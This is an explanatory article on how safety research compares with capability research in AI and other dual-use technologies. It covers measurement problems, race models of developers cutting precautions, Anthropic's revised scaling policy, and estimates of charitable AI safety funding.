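# Safety versus capability research investment in AI and other dual-use technologies

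## What are safety research and capability research, and how are they compared?

Capability research is meant to make a technology more powerful, cheaper or more widely usable. Safety research is meant to find, understand or reduce the harm the technology can cause, by accident or by misuse. People compare the two to judge whether knowledge of how to prevent harm is keeping up with the technology's power. The usual measure is the safety share, which is safety research as a percentage of all research in a field, counted in money, people or papers.

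Capability research includes designing AI models that learn from less data, inventing faster ways to edit genomes, and trying to get more electricity out of the same nuclear fuel. Safety research in the same fields includes searching for inputs that trick an AI model into harmful answers, measuring how often a modified virus escapes from a lab cabinet, and working out how fast a reactor core heats up after a coolant pipe breaks.

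All three fields are dual-use, meaning the same technology can serve beneficial or harmful ends. A centrifuge that enriches uranium for a power station can enrich it further for a bomb. An AI system that finds flaws in software can help defenders fix them or attackers exploit them, and a study of how a virus spreads could guide a vaccine maker or a weapon maker. Trade law uses the term more narrowly. EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, a summary of the European Union's rules, defines dual-use items as those with both civil and military uses. In biology, the harmful use need not be military. The University of California's *Dual Use Research of Concern and Pathogens with Enhanced Pandemic Potential* covers any legitimate work whose results could serve harmful purposes as well as good ones.

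Classifying research by its purpose can overlook dangerous results, as biology shows most clearly. If a virologist makes a virus more transmissible in order to prepare a vaccine, the work counts as safety research by purpose, even if it also advances capability. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) considers outcomes as well as aims. It bars federal money for experiments that seek, achieve or run a substantial risk of achieving any of seven results, among them making a pathogen spread more easily or weakening a vaccine's effect, if serious consequences for society could follow. Asking scientists to classify their own work is also unreliable. The World Health Organization (WHO) warned in *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) that many researchers may not recognise when their work has dual-use potential.

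### What can be counted

The obvious way to compare safety and capability research is by spending. Government agencies publish budgets that anyone can add up. Companies rarely report the two kinds of research separately, and when one team does both, someone has to decide how to split its wages. Writers who lack a figure for AI capability research often use capital expenditure instead, meaning spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. But much of that hardware serves paying customers, so dividing safety grants by data-centre spending compares research with something that is only partly research.

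Safety and capability research can be compared by counting full-time-equivalent staff, with two half-time researchers counting as one. This works even when budgets are secret, if names and job titles are public. But it leaves out equipment, so a researcher with ten thousand chips counts the same as one with a laptop.

Computing time would capture that difference, and in AI it may be the input that teams compete for hardest. But companies seldom disclose how they divide it, and it misses work that needs hardly any, such as theory or user interviews. It is also of little use as a measure of research in a virology lab.

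The remaining option is to count papers, which are public, dated and easy to collect. But a count gives a paper that took a weekend the same weight as one that took three years, and it omits work that companies don't publish. The data can also be rough. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, whose index begins only in 2023, and it used a language model to sort them by title alone.

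The choice of unit can affect the comparison more than anything else. A hypothetical company has 100 researchers, 20 of whom work on safety. The safety team uses 2% of the computing time but writes 15 of the company's 30 published papers, because management keeps most capability results secret. The company could correctly report its safety share as 20% by staff, 2% by computing time or 50% by papers.

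### Where safety research stops

Researchers disagree on whether AI safety includes fairness, robustness to attack and ordinary product reliability. Failures in all three areas do harm, as when a bank's lending model turns down qualified applicants from one ethnic group, a driver-assistance system misreads a stop sign because someone has put stickers on it, or a chatbot invents a court case.

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues for a broad definition of the field that covers preventing or reducing any harm from AI systems. The much narrower *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023) includes only research bearing on catastrophes that would permanently curtail humanity's potential, including extinction. It was written by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds such research. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) falls somewhere between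 the two. It calls AI safety "a fuzzy catch-all" for technical work on unintended behaviour, and for its own count it searched for three areas: robustness, interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model) and reward learning (teaching a model what people want from it).

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which works with CSET's analysts, needed a figure for AI safety research in its Research Almanac, a public database of research trends. ETO reports that it found no authoritative journal, category or standard to use, so it defined safety research as research focused on making AI systems perform their intended functions, with minimal adverse side effects, in real-world conditions.

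CSET staff then labelled articles by hand and revised the definition over several rounds. Since nobody could read the whole literature, ETO wrote simple rules based on keywords and other features, such as publication year, and kept those that were right at least 74% of the time when they flagged an article. ETO used these rules to provisionally label a large training set, trained a classifier on it, and ran the classifier on every English-language AI article in its collection. The published count is therefore a model's approximation of how people would apply the definition, and ETO asks readers to treat it as an estimate.

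ETO's definition of safety research depends heavily on the phrase "intended functions." Because developers often don't state their intent, ETO assumes they don't intend anything a reasonable outsider would condemn. It therefore treats illegal discrimination by a credit-scoring system as a side effect and counts research on bias as safety research. Research on robustness, explainability and testing under real conditions also counts. Work on general accuracy doesn't, even though more accurate systems are often more robust. Nor does work on AI that detects crime or computer break-ins, because those dangers exist without AI.

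ETO calls the result broad by design. Even so, its *Still a drop in the bucket* found that safety was a small part of AI research through 2023. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported that some people in the field criticized extending "AI safety" beyond existential risk, while others praised it.

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) chose the narrower definition of safety that AI companies use in their safety frameworks, which centres on misalignment, misuse and loss of control in highly capable systems. Silva classed fairness separately as ethics, and the robustness of narrow models as reliability.

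| Research on | ETO | CSET | Silva |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted bias | In | Not searched for | Mostly out (ethics) |
| Attacks on image-recognition models | In | In | Out (reliability) |
| Attacks on language models | In | In | In |
| Privacy-preserving training | Mostly out | Not searched for | Out (ethics) |
| Public policy | Mostly out | Out | In, for highly capable AI |

The share of papers that count as safety research depends on how broadly safety is defined. Silva's collection holds 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Only 28 of them, or 0.04%, are about controlling untrustworthy models, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Silva's full safety class has 2,182 papers, or 3.1%, and adding the ethics class brings the total to 6,408, or 9.2%. Including reliability research would raise it further.

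Two careful teams can also classify the same paper differently. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched conference papers for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove false matches. Silva compared the two studies' labels for the conferences both covered. The labels agreed closely on ethics, but Roytburg and Miller's safety class was wider because it includes robustness and explainability work that Silva classifies separately as reliability. A paper on protecting an image-recognition model from doctored pictures can therefore count as safety research in Roytburg and Miller's study but as reliability research in Silva's.

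A fixed definition doesn't remove the problem, because someone still has to apply it. Silva gave a second language model the same instructions and had it judge a sample of papers on whether each one's safety or ethics concern was central enough to count. The two models agreed 85% of the time, but most papers pass this test, so the models would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which sets chance agreement at 0 and perfect agreement at 1, was only moderate, at 0.46.

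The definition of safety research affects more than how the research is counted. Roytburg and Miller describe a "distraction argument" from critics who think attention to speculative catastrophes takes money and talent away from people whom AI is harming now. They contrast this with engineers' complaint that calls for justice are hard to turn into changes to a model. Silva argues that the narrow definition determines whose harm counts as a catastrophe and whose counts as mere bias. Official definitions of scope also change. The *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 30 countries and international bodies advise on, addressed bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact in 2025, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed the next edition to risks at the frontier of AI capability. A count tied to that report's scope would have dropped between editions even if researchers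 had kept doing the same work.

The total number of AI papers used to calculate safety's share is also uncertain. CSET's *Identifying AI Research* compared four ways of deciding which publications are about AI, including keyword searches and clusters of papers that cite one another, and found that they identify different sets of papers. If one method finds 10,000 AI papers and another finds 25,000, the same 500 safety papers make up 5% of the field by the first count and 2% by the second.

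### Three meanings of catching up

A claim that safety research is catching up can mean that its share of research is rising, that it is arriving in time, or that the technology is doing less harm, and one of these can be true while another is false.

Safety spending can grow while its share of combined safety and capability spending falls. If safety spending triples from 10 to 30 while capability spending grows from 100 to 500, safety's share falls by more than a third, from 9.1% (10 out of 110) to 5.7% (30 out of 530). A funder could truthfully report the increase, and a critic the decline. To hold the share steady, safety spending would have had to grow fivefold, to 50. Some writers divide safety spending by capability spending instead of by the total, which turns the same figures into a fall from 10% to 6%, so comparing two sources requires checking which denominator each uses.

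Safety research catches up, in the sense of arriving in time, if it answers the known hazards before the technology comes into wide use. This test is lenient because it leaves out hazards nobody had thought of. The 30 units in the example might be more than enough to meet it or far too few, and we can't tell which from the share. An investigator needs to know the years when people recognised a hazard, when research gave a usable answer, and when use became widespread. Bengio and colleagues see a timing problem in AI, where systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. They call the result an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait.

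Most people want less harm, but it is the hardest of the three to attribute to research. Rates and totals can move in opposite directions. If use of a technology grows tenfold while accidents per use fall by half, total accidents rise fivefold. Harm can also fall for reasons unrelated to research, such as new laws, better-trained operators or a drop in use.

Safety progress is even harder to judge when disasters are rare, because long periods can pass without one whether the risk is low or high. A plant with a 1% chance of a major accident each year has about a 90% chance of going a decade without one (0.99^10). At 10% a year, it still has about a 35% chance, so ten years without an accident are weak evidence that anyone has solved the problem.

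### Neglectedness and the meaning of a low share

Neglectedness is how few resources a problem receives relative to its importance. A low share of research spending on safety doesn't by itself show neglect, because it measures only the resources. Suppose two fields each spend 2% of their research money on safety. In one, the worst plausible harm is a skin rash, and a few months of standard tests would show whether it occurs. In the other, an accident could kill thousands of people, and nobody yet knows how to test for the danger. Safety is obviously neglected only in the second field.

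Differences in cost further complicate the comparison. Capability research can need enormous computing hardware, while a safety study needs a few people and access to the finished product. If the price of chips doubled, capability spending could rise from 100 to 200 while safety spending stayed at 10. Safety's share of total spending would then fall from 9.1% to 4.8%, even though the amount of research on both sides had not changed.

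Showing that a field underinvests in safety requires an estimate of what additional safety spending would achieve. If another $1 million would prevent $5 million of expected harm, and no other use of the money would do as much good, the field is spending too little on safety even if safety already gets 40% of research spending. If it would prevent only $100,000 of harm and bring no other benefit, the field may be spending too much even at 2%. Such estimates are unreliable for new technologies, which is probably why people use safety's share of spending instead. A low share is a fair reason to investigate a large or poorly understood hazard, but it doesn't show how large the hazard is or how much it would cost to study.

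## Why do developers and funders tend to put capability first?

Safety research can be worth far more to society than it costs and still lose money for the company that does it. Suppose $1 million of research would prevent $5 million of expected harm, but only $600,000 of that harm would fall on the developer, through lost sales and lawsuits. The other $4.4 million would fall on people who never bought the product, a harm to outsiders that economists call an externality. A developer that pays for the research ends up $400,000 worse off, so a manager who looks only at the company's accounts will turn it down. Capability research affects outsiders too, often for the better, but it also gives the company something to sell.

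Safety knowledge is also easy to copy. Once a team publishes a way to stop a model from giving harmful answers, its rivals can use it too. That makes the knowledge a public good, which many can use at once and which its producer can't easily withhold from those who don't pay. Companies tend to underfund public goods because each would rather let another pay. Capability findings leak as well, so copying can't be the whole explanation. But a company that keeps a capability finding secret can sell a better product until rivals work it out, while keeping a safety method secret leaves people unprotected from harm by rivals' products.

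The benefits of a new technology usually show up before its harms. A company that discounts the future at 10% a year treats a $100 million loss 20 years away as a loss of about $15 million today, and the managers who made the decision may have left long before the loss occurs. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, points to asbestos, DDT, leaded petrol and CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer. Their inventors all meant to help people. Few people listened to critics at the time, because the benefits looked large and the harms were easy to dispute.

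Funders with nothing to sell face some of the same pressure. A government agency can show legislators a faster chip or a new drug, while the best result of a safety project may be an accident that never happens. Governments also compete with one another, which adds a separate pressure. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a model of rival AI developers, separates discounting, harm to others and the contest for first place. The distinction matters because a developer that cares about harm may still cut corners if it fears losing to one that doesn't.

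### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The risk of disaster then depends only on the winner's precautions. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

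In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the hostility between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. They looked for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

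If two fully hostile teams (μ = 1) know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, and both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team then cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5%. Its AI now fails one time in ten, but its expected payoff still rises to 0.536 (0.595 × 0.9). The careful team's payoff falls to 0.405, which gives it a reason to cut safety too.

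Teams stop cutting safety when they would lose as much from a further cut as they would gain. A small cut of size ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and beating the rival is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also adds ε of risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is 1/*n* of cases with *n* teams. Setting *s* × *e*/μ equal to 1/*n* gives *s* = μ/(*e* × *n*), or complete safety if that exceeds 1. In the two-team example, *s* is 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Each team's expected payoff is 0.25, half of what each would have had if neither had cut.

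The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derived give these chances of disaster:

| Setting | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full hostility, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, full hostility, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, half the hostility, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, full hostility, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

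In most settings, adding teams makes the race more dangerous. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of five teams wins only a fifth of the time. Each therefore has less to lose by making a win riskier, while cutting safety still gives it the same advantage. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters far more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors. At μ = 10 and full hostility, the chance of disaster is about 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

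Lower hostility helps because losing to a careful rival is then easier to accept. A higher μ helps because winning then depends more on talent and less on skimping on safety.

When all capabilities are public, the gap between the top two teams determines the outcome. Suppose the leader's capability is 0.8, the follower's is 0.6, and hostility is at its maximum. The leader can choose a safety level of 0.2 and still win, because the follower could overtake it only by dropping every precaution, which would guarantee a disaster. If the leader chose more safety than that, the follower would try to overtake it, because it could win while still taking some precautions. In general, the leader can choose a safety level equal to its lead divided by the level of hostility, *e*. At full hostility, the chance of disaster is 80% with a lead of 0.2 and 20% with a lead of 0.8.

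Armstrong and colleagues concluded that knowing more about capabilities can make a race more dangerous. That conclusion rests partly on their assumption that any lead, however small, wins the race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, replaced this assumption with a contest between two states in which luck plays a part. They call the weight given to performance "decisiveness." At a decisiveness of 1, a state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 52% of the time. At 6 it wins 65% of the time, and at 50 it almost always wins.

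More decisive races are usually more dangerous because a small cut in safety improves a state's odds of winning by more. Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that complete ignorance is never riskier than each state knowing only its own capability, which agrees with the older model. But making capabilities public is more dangerous than keeping them private only in highly decisive races. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety sharply, and in less decisive races the first effect is larger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh that also counts against secrecy, since hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace.

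Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s as an example of the harm ignorance can do. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, so the United States built quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40, and learned that the Soviet Union had four. This is good evidence that a mistaken fear of falling behind can speed up a race, but weaker evidence about safety, because it doesn't show whether anyone skipped precautions to build the missiles.

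Emery-Xu and colleagues' account of the atomic bomb has a similar weakness. Early estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ran from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries still published important results. As the estimates narrowed, American spending on the Manhattan Project grew, reaching 0.4% of US GDP by 1944. The researchers think safety received relatively less, but their evidence is the decision to go ahead with the first test despite the physicist Edward Teller's fear that it might ignite the atmosphere. They give no safety budget, and calculations by the project's scientists had suggested that ignition was improbable.

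Emery-Xu and colleagues also use the model to quantify the public-good problem. They let the loser's carelessness cause harm too, as it would if both sides ran dangerous tests. If the two states contribute equally to overall safety, are fully hostile and don't know their capabilities, each chooses half as much safety as it would if only the winner's precautions counted, because its precautions slow it down just as much but give it only half the protection.

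It is less clear what a team does when it falls well behind. In the original model, a distant follower gives up trying to overtake. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found that a follower that is weak or only moderately hostile to the leader often holds off from using a risky technology until it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that, in the same group's work, a wider gap raises the risk when hostility is high.

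Real people may not give up so readily either. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had pairs of participants choose between safe and unsafe development. The experimenters kept the rules of the race the same but varied the personal consequences of taking risks. They found that falling behind drove participants to choose unsafe development. This fits a hard-pressed company better than the calm follower in the 2013 model does, although the participants had no engineers, customers or board to answer to.

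### When safety gets cheaper

Better safety research makes it easier to be careful, but that may not be enough to stop developers from putting capability first. Robert Trager, a political scientist, worked with Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe to model how competitors respond when safety becomes easier. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains the model, whose initials stand for "safety-performance tradeoff." In the model, a developer's level of safety limits the performance it can reach. A developer that accepts more risk can build a more capable system and earn more from it if nothing goes wrong.

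A safety breakthrough shifts that limit. Suppose it cuts the risk of disaster from a system with a performance of 100 from 10% to 5%. The developer can keep the performance at 100 and take the lower risk, or build a system with a performance of 120, return to a 10% risk and pull ahead of its rivals. If every developer chooses the second option, the breakthrough produces more capable systems and no less danger. Economists call this risk compensation. Modeling Cooperation compares it with seat belts and bicycle helmets, where careless behaviour usually reduces the safety benefit but doesn't cancel it. Competition reduces the benefit further, and in the model it can cancel it entirely.

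Whether a safety improvement leads developers to push performance further depends on how careful they were to begin with. Developers who care little about safety may already be pushing performance as far as they practically can. If so, they can't respond to the improvement by going further, and it lowers the risk. Fairly careful developers can still speed up, and for them only a large improvement is sure to make the outcome safer.

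This argument is only against expecting research alone to solve the problem. Modeling Cooperation notes that a breakthrough can leave total risk higher than before, but calls this highly unlikely in practice because it requires restrictive assumptions. It is also hard to judge how well the model applies to real companies, since outsiders can rarely tell whether a developer released a more powerful system because it had become safer or because the system was ready.

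### Customers, courts and cooperation

The 2013 race model leaves out customers and courts, which can both punish carelessness. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, where users quickly taught it to use racial slurs and deny the Holocaust. Nielsen argues that the embarrassment helped push OpenAI and Anthropic to develop ways of suppressing such behaviour. These include reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and Constitutional AI, which trains it on written principles. A company selling a chatbot to banks has an obvious reason to pay for this work.

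Aviation is Nielsen's best example. Airline deaths per passenger have fallen roughly fiftyfold in 50 years, and he sees Boeing's billions of dollars in losses over the 737 MAX as a sign that the market punishes unsafe aircraft. But aviation is also among the most heavily regulated industries, so market pressure can't explain all of the improvement.

Liability can make a company bear the losses it causes others. If the developer in the earlier example had to compensate everyone its product harmed, the $1 million of research would save it $5 million, so it would fund it. But courts need to know who caused the harm, and a company can't pay out more than it has. If a firm worth $5 billion caused $50 billion of damage, others would bear 90% of the loss.

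Nielsen argues that markets generally supply safety well when a failure harms customers immediately and they can see what caused it. Markets do badly when the harm takes decades to appear, as it did with asbestos and cigarettes, or when it falls on third parties or the public, as air pollution does. Markets can still supply safety when failures are rare. Airlines fly so often that the industry keeps learning from crashes despite their rarity, but no industry can learn this way from a catastrophe that can happen only once.

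Nielsen expects markets to handle many of the dangers of highly advanced AI badly. A company that helps design new drugs will take credit for them, but he doubts that it will take responsibility if someone uses the same knowledge, through another company's model, to design something lethal. When the market doesn't supply protection, people can organise it in other ways, as they have with fire, which spreads from one owner's building to another's. Nielsen notes that by 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety, much of it to meet building codes that many people dislike.

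Competitors can also agree to be careful. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) identifies five conditions that make such agreement easier: high trust, a large shared gain if everyone behaves responsibly, a large shared loss if nobody does, little to gain from cheating, and little to lose from being cheated.

The two-team race illustrates these conditions. Mutual care was worth 0.5 to each team and the full race only 0.25, so both could gain a lot from an agreement. If one team cut its care to 0.9, it gained just 0.036 and the other lost 0.095. That gain was small compared with what the teams could lose together, but without trust it was enough to start the cutting. Askell and her co-authors add that developers may think their interests conflict more than they do, because they focus on who is ahead rather than on how well everyone does.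 Correcting that belief is easier than changing the technology, but it won't help where the advantage of being first really is enormous.

### Anthropic's revised policy

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, publishes a Responsible Scaling Policy with rules for slowing down when safety requires it. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original version, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures can't keep up. The commitment didn't depend on competitors making the same one, though Anthropic warned that it might revise key commitments if they didn't.

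Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic explains the change as a collective action problem, in which parties acting alone can't secure what they all want. It argues that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. It also says this situation has not yet arisen. The revision is therefore evidence that Anthropic expected competition to make a pause too damaging, but not that a rival had already forced it to act.

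An appendix to Anthropic's policy keeps the promise to pause in two cases, although some news coverage reported that the promise was gone. Both cases involve "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines for now as those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and deployment as needed for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and its own protections are weaker than theirs.

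The first promise closely matches the race model with public capabilities, in which a leader can take about as much care over safety as its lead allows. The second is the kind of conditional cooperation that Askell and her co-authors recommend, because a rival that takes precautions has less reason to fear that Anthropic will take advantage of its caution. But a single careless competitor releases Anthropic from the second promise. Anthropic also concedes in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether either case applies.

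That leaves a close race in which at least one rival is careless, the situation where the models predict the most danger. The appendix contains no promise to delay in that case. Anthropic must still publish regular reports on the risks of its AI models. If it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that other developers' AI models pose risks anyway, it must describe the competition and explain how that affected its decision. If that argument plays a major part in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

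*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes a justification for the change besides competition. The old rules were meant to force caution, but finding that a model had crossed a danger threshold could trigger expensive protections or a pause. Anthropic therefore had an incentive not to find this, which could have discouraged it from looking hard for hazards.

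An Anthropic insider who had pushed for the revision defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The insider points to that earlier warning and argues that the company could always change the policy, but accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post replied that the old text plainly read as unconditional, so the change was massive. The sentence about pausing does read the way the commenter says, but the warning about other developers always made the promise weaker than it sounded.

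Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* governs when the company trains and releases models, but doesn't set a budget for safety research. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, partly because it acknowledges that safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities." The company calls these public goals rather than hard commitments, but says it will try not to lower them just because it can't meet them. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, still contains the roadmap and an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

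## How much money goes to AI safety and how much to AI capability?

Charitable funders put about $500 million into AI safety in 2025 and expect to put in more than three times as much in 2026. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on capital investments in 2025, or roughly $800 for every $1 of that year's charitable safety funding. But much of the $410 billion paid for machines that serve customers, and the $500 million leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. Other choices of what to count give ratios of safety to capability spending from about 1:20 to 1:9,000.

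### What charitable funders give

The most detailed public list of AI safety funders is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, which runs a platform for charitable grants. Manifund last updated the list on 1 November, and many of the figures are best guesses from public information.

| Funder | 2025, $ million | Expected in 2026, $ million | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
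| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | The funder's forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | A target on a page since removed |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | The funder's upper limit for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | Not listed | 100 | The funder's plan |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Its main grant round |
| Seven smaller funders | 32 | 138 | Mostly estimates |
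| Sum | 566 | 1,852 | |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for 72% of the 2025 funding. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Manifund put Coefficient's 2025 grants at $409 million by adding the public grant lists of two of its funds, one for AI ($324 million) and one for global catastrophic risks ($85 million). Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives a lower figure of $351 million for its 2025 commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding. Using that figure reduces the 2025 total from $566 million to $508 million, which is the total used from here on.

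Manifund describes the $1 billion for 2026 as money for catastrophic risks, which would include pandemics. But Coefficient Giving says it is on track to commit over $1 billion to its AI work alone, and it reports its biosecurity grants separately, at more than $150 million so far in 2026. Coefficient Giving is the better authority on its own budget, so the $1 billion probably doesn't include biosecurity.

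This figure may also need reducing because commitments can cover several years. Coefficient's staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI models, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Coefficient also approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation that will work on alignment, meaning getting AI systems to do what people intend. In August alone, Coefficient committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025. Some of that money will pay for work in 2027 or later.

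Manifund's figure of $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns part of OpenAI, is much less certain because it is a guess at the full year's total. The foundation gave away only about $7.6 million in 2024, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). That included $1 million for an AI safety fund and $950,000 for research at the University of California, Berkeley, on "superalignment", which means keeping control of AI systems that surpass people. By June 2026 the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, according to *Resilience in the age of AI* by Zaremba, who heads that programme.

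AI resilience is also broader than AI safety research. Zaremba lists four areas: engineered pandemics, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. If the programme split $250 million evenly, about $62 million would go to model safety. The actual split is unknown because the foundation had not published a list of the grants by 1 November. Approved money can also take time to arrive. Manifund cites a September report by Inside Philanthropy that the foundation had approved over $750 million in grant agreements across all its programmes but paid out less than $200 million.

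Some money appears in the list twice. For example, Coefficient funds BlueDot Impact, which trains people in AI safety and makes small grants. Manifund doesn't think such overlaps change the overall picture, and the overlaps it gives amounts for are small. BlueDot's entire entry for 2026 is $11 million.

A bigger problem is that the $508 million includes money for other causes. Macroscopic's $100 million limit also covers animal welfare. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* classifies 86% of the money recommended for 89 organisations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025 as AI funding, or about $30 million. AI safety grants also pay for training courses, policy work and conferences as well as research. The $508 million is therefore closer to an upper limit on what these funders gave to AI safety research than to a measure of it, although it omits some smaller donors.

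### Growth since 2024

McAleese's *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, first written in 2023 and updated in January 2025, is the usual starting point for estimating safety funding. It puts the 2024 total at $111.2 million, including $63.6 million from Open Philanthropy, $13.2 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, $10 million from the US National Science Foundation and $9.9 million from a one-off OpenAI grant programme. McAleese counted only work aimed at risks from advanced AI and left out fairness, privacy and disinformation.

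About half of the apparent fivefold growth in funding in a year, from this total of $111 million to Manifund's 2025 total of $566 million, comes from a change in counting. Coefficient now says it committed $168 million in 2024, more than two and a half times what McAleese found in its public grants. Coefficient's figure includes security work and fieldbuilding, and its public database omits some large grants. Manifund found, for instance, that the $160 million for Resolution was missing.

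With Coefficient's own figures used for both years and government money left out, funding grew about two and a half times, from about $206 million in 2024 to $508 million in 2025. If expectations hold, it will more than triple in 2026. Coefficient's figures alone, which avoid mixing sources, show the same pattern: $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and over $1 billion in 2026. By McAleese's count, Open Philanthropy had given AI safety about $336 million in total by the time he was writing, less than Coefficient committed in August 2026.

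Expectations about AI safety funding have been wrong before. One reader of McAleese's post projected $189 million for 2024, including $30 million from the Future of Life Institute, whose giving McAleese later estimated at $5 million. The Navigation Fund, set up by the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund says this does not seem to have materialised. The worst case was the FTX Future Fund, which by McAleese's estimate gave AI safety projects about $32 million between February and August 2022. The cryptocurrency exchange behind the fund went bankrupt that November, and many recipients of the fund's later grants had to return the money.

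### Governments and companies

Government money is harder to add up, because the same agencies often do research, test models and advise ministers. The British government announced £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, but that was a total rather than an annual research budget. The institute's Alignment Project, which funds outside researchers, has more than £27 million (about $35 million). Manifund lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and several charitable funders among the project's backers, so not all of this is public money, and adding the whole sum to the charitable total would count some of it twice.

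In the United States, the National Science Foundation planned to spend $20 million on AI safety over 2023 and 2024, including $5 million from Open Philanthropy. A newer US programme, AI Forge, funds university research on interpretability, control and robustness through one-year awards of about $1.5 million. The White House also asked Congress for $65 million in the 2025 fiscal year to establish a US AI Safety Institute, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #33*. Congress had not approved that money, which was to pay for guidelines and tests as well as research. The budget of the European Union's AI Office isn't a research figure either, because the office has to enforce the AI Act.

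Companies disclose even less. McAleese estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and the start-up Conjecture together spent $32 million a year on safety teams, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. He multiplied the number of safety researchers by their average wage, then doubled the result to cover benefits, offices, travel and computing. For example, eighty researchers earning $200,000 each would cost $32 million a year.

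The weak step is doubling wages to estimate total costs, which McAleese based on two nonprofits: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose total costs were 1.6 times its wages, and Redwood Research, where they were 3.3 times. A safety team inside OpenAI can use far more computing than either, and McAleese says his estimate is probably conservative. The estimate also predates the companies' largest recent growth.

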